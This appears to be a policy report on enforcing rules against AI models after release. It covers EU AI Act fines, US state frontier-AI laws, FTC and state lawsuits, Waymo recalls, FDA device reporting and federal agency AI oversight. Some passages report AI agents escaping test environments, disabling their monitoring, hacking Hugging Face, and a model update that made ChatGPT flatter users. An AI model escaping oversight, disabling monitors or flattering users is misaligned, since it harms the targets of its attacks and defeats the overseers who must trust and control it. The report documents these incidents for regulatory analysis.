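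Suppose the AI Office tests the hypothetical Montreal firm's model and finds that it gives useful help with a biological weapon. The office can first invite the firm to a structured dialogue. If the firm offers to block the dangerous requests and let an outside tester confirm the fix, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. It can reopen the case if the firm breaks the promise or the fix doesn't work.

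The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. This power is in the Commission's own procedural rules, not in the AI Act, so a developer would probably argue in court that the Commission had exceeded its mandate. The rules also list model weights among the things evaluators can request, while Article 92 of the act does not.

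A fine takes longer. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission sends its preliminary findings to the developer, which has at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages. To set the amount, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the developer has made. It has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

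PPC Land reports that enforcement will start in August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, a year later than for newer ones. Developers will have retired many of the older models by then.

### Penalties under the state laws

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces California's penalty clause, which lets the attorney general sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have similar clauses. Smaller frontier developers in all three states must also report critical safety incidents, but these clauses set no penalty for smaller developers that fail to report.

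Legislators in California and New York reduced the maximum fines before their laws took effect. California's SB 53 originally had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The amendments that lowered it also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, which later helped keep the Hugging Face attack outside the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls that gap a mistake. New York first set its maximums at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

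New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence that officials could take away, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a developer that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes. New York charges the same. A company could therefore operate unregistered for a year for $365,000 plus its unpaid fees, although prosecutors might ask a court to stop it under other laws.

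The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, reported in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). In September the group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). No fine had been reported in either case by early December.

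### The largest possible fines

The table shows the most a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year could pay for a single violation, and how long it would take to earn that much.

| Regime | Largest fine | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| California | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
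| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| South Korea | About $20,000 | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |

If the developer failed to report ten incidents, it could owe $10 million in California and $28 million in New York, which is still only 0.14% of its revenue. The penalty clauses don't specify how to count violations, so lawyers could argue over whether a company that ignored its framework for a month broke the law once or 30 times.

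The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so fines can be much heavier for small developers relative to their turnover. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory lose 30% of it, though the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate.

### What American authorities can do without a new law

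No federal agency can order a developer to recall a chatbot the way the highway safety regulator can order a carmaker to recall a car. The nearest general power is the FTC's authority over deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could easily act against a developer that advertised its tests as sealed off from the internet while knowing that agents had escaped, but would find it harder to act against one that had made no promises.

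The FTC can ask a judge to halt a practice while a case continues. It can also require a company to destroy software. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition algorithms built from users' pictures. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek about $53,000 for each violation of that order.

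The FTC's approach also changes with the administration. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that could generate fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the order, saying the order burdened AI innovation.

Other federal powers depend on who made the technology or who uses it. The Commerce Department can ban dealings in technology from foreign adversaries, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024, and it could try the same with a Chinese chatbot. The federal government can also restrict American models. In June 2026, it limited the use of two Anthropic models to US citizens.

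State attorneys general have been more active. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT by mid-November.

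California filed its own case on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a judge stop conduct that endangers the community. A judge could therefore order OpenAI to change how it tests models, even though the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

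Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is also seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000 across the two entities, but courts can also count each misleading statement to the public separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

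### Switching off a hosted model

A developer can block a hosted model within hours, or restore an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began to reverse the change three days later.

The developer's customers suffer much of the harm from a sudden shutdown. A hospital that uses the model to draft discharge letters may have no replacement ready, and an agent halfway through moving a company's files could leave them in disorder. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which is a rough indication of how long an orderly replacement takes.

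Regulators can often reduce the danger with less disruption than a full withdrawal. They could order the developer to disconnect a model from the internet but let it keep answering questions, limit a risky skill to customers who have proved their identity, or block new users while existing ones look for an alternative. Restricting access by country is easy, but users can get around it with software that disguises their location.

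### Weights that people have already downloaded

The AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system, which keeps it from reaching more customers, and recalling it, which means getting it back or disabling it. A developer of an open-weight model can comply with a withdrawal by deleting the model's download page, but it cannot carry out a recall because it has no access to the computers that hold the copies.

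In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with approved researchers. About a week later, somebody put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies continued to spread.

An order against an open-weight model can still limit its use. Websites such as Hugging Face can remove the model, and the government can tell cloud companies and other large businesses to stop running it. Fewer new users will then find it. But a criminal who already has the file can keep using it and share it with others. If the model is dangerous because it is good at hacking, the government may achieve more by warning network operators and helping them fix the flaws it can exploit.

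Officials also have to decide whether to act against a model or the service built on it. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025, the order covered the company's handling of Italians' personal data. Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights legally, or use the model through an American company that hosted its own copy.

### Actions against chatbots so far

Governments have restricted general-purpose chatbots several times, mostly under laws on privacy or online content.

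| Service | Authority | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy's privacy regulator | Order of 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data | OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes and reopened on 28 April |
| ChatGPT | Italy's privacy regulator | €15 million fine, announced in December 2024 | A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Italy's privacy regulator | Order of 30 January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied to it |
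| DeepSeek | South Korea's privacy regulator | Pause on new downloads from 15 February 2025 | Downloads resumed on 28 April after changes |
| Grok (xAI) | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocks in January 2026 over sexualised images of real people | Both restored access within about three weeks |

The order against ChatGPT led OpenAI to make changes within a month. The regulator had objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and an age check. The fine came 21 months after the order, and a court overturned it. OpenAI had said the fine was nearly 20 times what it earned in Italy during the period concerned.

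DeepSeek's case shows how much these orders depend on the developer's interest in the market. Its apps had already disappeared from Italian app stores when the regulator acted, and the company answered the regulator's questions by saying it did not operate in Italy. It cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which had closed a separate case by January 2026 after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings that its answers might be false.

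### Too small and too late, or too unpredictable?

Lawyers at Bond, Schoeneck & King call the stakes under New York's law "modest". If skipping a month of safety tests would bring the $20 billion developer an extra $50 million, a guaranteed fine of $1 million would not change its decision. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would change it if the developer thought it had more than about an 8% chance of paying.

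Fines may also come too late. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, and a trial could take years, during which OpenAI will release more models. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter developers from risking a catastrophe, because a developer that causes one may go bankrupt long before it has paid for the damage. He proposes larger damages in cases where a developer causes limited harm but could easily have caused a disaster.

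Companies object more to uncertainty than to small, fixed fines. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, even though it carried penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Open-ended liability worries companies more because they cannot estimate it in advance. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming model in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. This shows that uncertainty can delay a release, although the dispute was mainly about privacy law and Meta had an interest in making regulation look burdensome.

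The California suit gives some support to the industry's warning that liability discourages candour, because a company lawyer might conclude from it that OpenAI should have published less. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had disabled their monitoring, and the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

But California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. According to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation. If the court agrees, withholding the information could cost the company more than disclosing it would have.

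Regulators could make fines more predictable without making them smaller. In competition cases, the European Commission publishes its method for calculating fines, which starts from a share of the relevant sales and multiplies it by the number of years the breach lasted. It also waives the fine for the first cartel member to confess and supply enough evidence. With similar rules for AI, a developer that discovered its own breach could estimate how much it would save by reporting it.

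## The record with driverless cars and medical devices

Two US agencies have had legal power over AI products for years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees cars, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices. Both can require reports, investigate defects and order recalls, so their records show what review after release can achieve when officials have these powers.

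### What carmakers must report

NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving in June 2021. It needed no new law, because its governing statute already lets it require reports from anyone. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep paying attention.

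The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it, and it named 106 in May 2026. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

| Crash | Deadline before June 2025 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | One day, then an update within ten | Five days |
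| An airbag deploys, with none of the above | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Five days | Five days for automated driving systems; no report for Level 2 |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | The following month | The following month, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |

The 2025 amendment also ended monthly reports from companies that had no crashes to report, and let one company report on behalf of several.

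A company's deadline for reporting a crash runs from when it hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. Failing to report can cost $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, far more than a frontier developer risks under the state laws.

NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because its staff often did not follow up on a report for several days, and because companies usually contacted it directly about the worst crashes. In one such case, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. With the longer deadline, NHTSA depends on companies continuing to tell it about serious crashes voluntarily before the report is due.

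### Waymo and the school buses

The order covers only crashes, so it did not alert NHTSA to one of the most serious defects found in Waymo's cars so far.

In mid-September 2025, Waymo installed new software on most of its fleet. The cars were already designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

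On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while pupils were getting off. The car hit nobody, so Waymo did not have to report the incident. NHTSA learned of it from the news media and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA had only one incident on file, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so investigators thought there had probably been others (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025).

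The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing school buses. Five of them came after Waymo told the district in writing on 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo's recall report shows that the company began installing the fix that day and finished on 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not have it yet.

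NHTSA followed up in an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, in which Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. NHTSA sent a formal request for information on 3 December, a day after Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

By the time of the recall, all 3,067 affected cars already had the new software, so the recall did not change the cars. But it required Waymo to publish the cause, the dates, the number of cars and the remedy, and NHTSA could then check whether the remedy worked.

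The recall may not have fixed the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The recall had corrected the software's priorities, but this time the remote assistant made the error. Better software would have helped only by not asking the assistant or by overruling the answer.

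On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

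Waymo finished updating its fleet about eight weeks after the Atlanta incident, and NHTSA took almost another year to open a formal inquiry into whether the update had worked. That is slow, but the laws on frontier models provide for no such follow-up check.

### California's freeway bar

Waymo's freeway problems followed a similar course until a state agency intervened. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's recall notice, Waymo had no fix ready, so it restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

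The cars later returned to freeways, and the problem recurred. Three entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

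Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every area where it had offered them, including Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California has no authority. On 20 November it announced two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and at the end of the month one still had no fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

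California could act this quickly because Waymo needs a state permit to carry passengers without a driver. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how the DMV added a freeway restriction to the permit but let the city service continue. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, so Waymo has to satisfy the DMV before it can return to freeways. American regulators have no equivalent permit to amend when a problem arises with a chatbot.

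### Waymo's injury figures

Waymo's cars may still be safer than human drivers. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

Waymo produced the figure itself but has published its method. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crashes the company reported to NHTSA with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities. They adjusted the human crash rates for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and left out freeways.

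They also raised the human crash rate, because people do not report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, an 82% reduction would shrink to about 74% (0.18 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.26), still a large advantage. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison.

Outsiders can check much of the crash count because the reports are mandatory and public, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. An injury rate also can't reveal every defect. The school-bus problem caused no collisions, so it did not affect the 82% figure.

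### Complaints about burden and secrecy

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates about 9,574 reports a year, each taking two hours and costing roughly $250. The annual total for the industry is about $2.4 million and 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 hours under the previous order.

Carmakers think this estimate is far too low. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Public Comments* (2026) argue that companies must study every crash they hear about to find the ones they have to report. Under a separate rule, carmakers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. But if each of those took an extra hour, the total cost would only double, to less than $5 million a year, or about 30 cents for each of the roughly 16 million vehicles the industry sells annually.

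The alliance makes a stronger case about procedure. It points out that about half of new cars now offer a form of Level 2 driving, and argues that a duty this broad should go through formal rulemaking. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation. It refused the alliance's other main request, to drop Level 2 systems from the order, because reports on those systems had contributed to many investigations.

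Safety advocates object that the public sees too little. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be secret. With the account blacked out, a researcher might learn that a car hit a cyclist at an intersection but not that the car had first stopped and then pulled out.

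Consumer Reports also complains that a company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month later. Its cars sent Ford data on how the system performed, but not on crashes. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's crash data were "likely not comprehensive", and it has recommended requiring new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of a reportable crash.

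NHTSA answered these and other comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) and kept the order unchanged. It pointed out that notice can come from any source, not just the car, but this does not help if no source tells the company. NHTSA also declined to collect near misses, because of the burden, or total mileage, because it uses the reports to find defects, not to rank companies. Without mileage, readers cannot tell from 50 reports by one company and five by another whose cars are safer.

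### How the FDA reviews devices in use

The FDA has to authorise most AI medical devices before a company can sell them, and had authorised more than 1,200 by mid-2025. Many read medical images, for example by marking a possible stroke on a brain scan. Manufacturers got most AI devices authorised by showing that they were similar to an existing device, often without a new clinical trial, so a lot remains to be learned from their use.

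A manufacturer has 30 days to report to the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same fault would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. If the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, it must report within five working days. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury, usually to the manufacturer alone. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

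The duty to report malfunctions covers near misses, which NHTSA and the state laws on frontier models mostly leave out. It also produces so many reports that since 2018 the FDA has let manufacturers summarise many malfunctions every quarter instead of reporting each one. Summary reporting can hide incidents from the public. Under an older summary scheme, companies had sent at least 1.1 million incident reports since 2016 to a database that the public could not see, Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019. The FDA then ended the scheme and published the data.

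Manufacturers start nearly all medical device recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one if a device is likely to cause serious harm. As with cars, a recall can be a software update. A manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within ten working days, and the FDA then grades the recall by how much harm the fault could do.

A significant change to a medical device usually needs a new application, which is awkward for software that improves with more data. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks.

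Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might let it retrain the software for a third make and release the new version without another application, provided that version still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that also looked for tumours would need a new application, however well it worked, because it would have a new purpose.

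### What adverse-event reports reveal

Researchers have found the FDA's reports on AI devices sparse. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's main public database of adverse events and found 943 reports for 823 devices between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, and most devices had none.

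Either most of the medical devices worked almost perfectly or people did not report their failures. Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting system is poorly suited to AI. Its forms are designed for reporting devices that break, but AI software can run normally while its accuracy declines, for instance because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. The reports also often lack basic information.

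Two other studies examined the contents of the reports. *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) classified 266 reports filed between 2015 and October 2021. Someone was harmed in 16% of them, and in 66% a hazard could have caused harm. Most problems (82%) involved the data going into the device, such as poor images. User mistakes made up only 7% but were about four times as likely to involve harm. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that AI might have contributed in 25% and could not tell in another 35% because the reports contained too little information.

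Recalls give a somewhat fuller picture because they do not depend on a doctor filling in a form, though somebody must still notice the fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

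None of these studies measures under-reporting, because that requires knowing how many failures happened. Suppose a program reads a million scans a year and misses 1,000 cancers it should have found. If the FDA receives only ten reports, it can't tell this program from one that missed ten cancers, all of which were reported. A doctor may discover a missed cancer a year later, and may blame the radiologist who read the scan with the program's help, or nobody.

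The most quoted figure dates from 1986, when the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress did not yet require hospitals to report problems, and nobody was using modern AI devices. To get a better estimate, researchers would have to take a sample of scans, use later medical records to establish which patients were ill, and compare the AI program's errors with those reported to the FDA. This would be expensive, and they would have to repeat it for each kind of device.

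### What carries over to general-purpose models

A crash is easy to recognise. It damages something, usually has witnesses, and often leaves a police report that officials can check against the company's account. NHTSA can therefore use reporting triggers that need almost no judgement, such as an airbag deploying. The deception clause in California's SB 53 requires far more judgement. Lawmakers could set a clearer trigger for some AI incidents by requiring a report whenever an agent enters a computer system without authorisation from either its operator or the system's owner. Most chatbot failures, such as giving bad advice or encouraging a delusion, have no trigger that clear.

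The school-bus case suggests that even in the easier field of driverless cars, officials should not depend on companies' reports. Journalists and a school district were able to find the violations because passing a stopped school bus is illegal and visible on video. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a victim that notices a break-in, as Hugging Face did. Someone who takes harmful advice from a chatbot in private may never realise it was wrong.

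Rates would be as useful for models as for cars, and developers could calculate them because they know roughly how many tasks their agents carry out. A regulator could ask for the number of break-ins per million tasks. Comparing agents with people would be harder than it was for Waymo, because there are no police records of how often office workers exceed their instructions.

The FDA can measure a medical device's errors against its stated purpose, which also limits what a company can change under an approved plan. A general-purpose model has no such limit, and no single set of test questions could show that a new version is as good as the last at everything people use it for. But an advance plan could still cover a particular danger. A developer might agree to call the testers back if a new version refuses fewer than 99% of a secret set of requests for help with biological weapons, and could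 otherwise update the model freely. That would give officials a clearer threshold than California's rule on substantial modifications.

Organizations that deploy a general-purpose model often narrow its purpose. If a hospital uses one only to draft discharge letters, its staff can count the letters with a wrong dose, even though the model's developer could not give an error rate across all uses. The count would be more useful if hospitals using the same model pooled their results, since a fault that one hospital sees twice a year might otherwise look like chance.

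## How US agencies check the AI they use themselves

Federal agencies also deploy AI themselves. Doctors at veterans' hospitals use it to help review colonoscopies, and immigration agents use it to identify people from photographs. The federal testing centre at NIST evaluates some of the commercial models that agencies buy, but each agency has to check its own uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for these checks.

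The main rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memo known as M-25-21. On 3 April 2025, it replaced a Biden administration memo but kept many of its safeguards. It was still in force in October 2026. OMB's later memo on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), refers agencies back to M-25-21.

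### What the rules require

Every agency must list its uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. Each entry describes a use, not a model, so a department that uses one chatbot to answer benefit questions and to rank job applicants must report two uses. The list covers planned, trial, active and recently retired uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can report 20 routine uses, such as transcribing meetings, collectively. They can withhold details that the law protects from disclosure, but they can't withhold details to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

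The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output an agency uses as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that have legal force or seriously affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and screening job applicants. An agency official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use isn't high-impact. The agency must then publish a summary of the reasons, as far as the law allows.

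Before an agency uses AI for a high-impact purpose, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, and sets a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official accepts the risk in writing.

After deployment, the agency must monitor the system for poor performance and harm, including problems caused by changes in the software or its use. It must train the people who operate the system and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision should be able to have a human review it and to appeal it.

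Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements for existing high-impact uses or stop using the AI. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular use if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary.

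### Mobile Fortify, step by step

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses an app called Mobile Fortify to check people's identities. An agent photographs a person's face or captures their fingerprints, and the app looks for a match in government records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) is the source for the early history, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) is the source for the June entry.

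| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Deployment | ICE started using the app on 20 May 2025 |
| Inventory entry | DHS listed it in January 2026 and classed it as high-impact |
| Impact assessment | Unfinished in January |
| Monitoring | Unfinished in January; "sufficient monitoring protocols" in place by the June update |
| Fail-safe and appeals | Neither in place in January |
| Deadline to comply or stop | 3 April 2026; DHS published no update by then |
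| Status in the June update | Still deployed |

ICE had been using the app for eight months before it appeared in the public inventory. If the requirements were still unmet on 3 April, ICE should have stopped using the app. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported in July that DHS had filled in most of the missing information on its high-impact uses, but outsiders still did not know what safeguards had been in place since April.

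The June entry also reveals little about whether Mobile Fortify works. ICE says it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another part of DHS operates. DHS published no error rate or monitoring results, so readers cannot tell whether the app names the wrong person in, for example, 0.5% of scans or 5%.

Information on what agencies' monitoring found and why they retired systems is missing partly because OMB's form has no fields for it. Agencies use the form to report whether they have a monitoring process.

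US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Hurricane Score in February 2019. The software rated people from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their immigration cases continued. ICE had retired it by July 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, told FedScoop that the software probably had not helped ICE as intended, but she was guessing. ICE could equally have retired it in response to the new rules.

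### How many uses there are

Agencies reported 3,611 individual uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the total. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*.

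GovExec puts the increase in disclosed AI uses from 2024 to 2025 at 105% and Brookings puts it at 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. Some of the increase is due to better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, Brookings' figure would fall to about 50%.

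Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A blank field might mean that an agency skipped the work or just didn't report it. Several agencies filled in more fields around the April deadline.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their responses and inventories varied widely:

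| Agency | Position soon after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or stopped any that fell short |
| NASA | Had one high-impact use, with monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
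| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce and Transportation | Had published no updated inventory |

The deadline probably led some agencies to stop or pause risky uses. But an agency could also avoid the requirements by relabeling a use, as the Energy Department did with every deployed use it had listed as high-impact.

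### Changes in the Homeland Security inventory

In January, DHS listed 51 of its active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". DHS accounted for roughly two in five of the 110 uses that agencies across the government put in the second category.

According to FedScoop, several changes in its later update reduced what the public could see. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a justification and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE moved its licence-plate tracking tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and removed the safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". The pilot exemption is meant for small, short trials, and ICE did not explain how a tool already in operation qualified.

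DHS also improved some inventory entries. It reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. It also disclosed the supplier and risks of a translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews. But that entry showed that ICE had been using the tool since June 2025, even though the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

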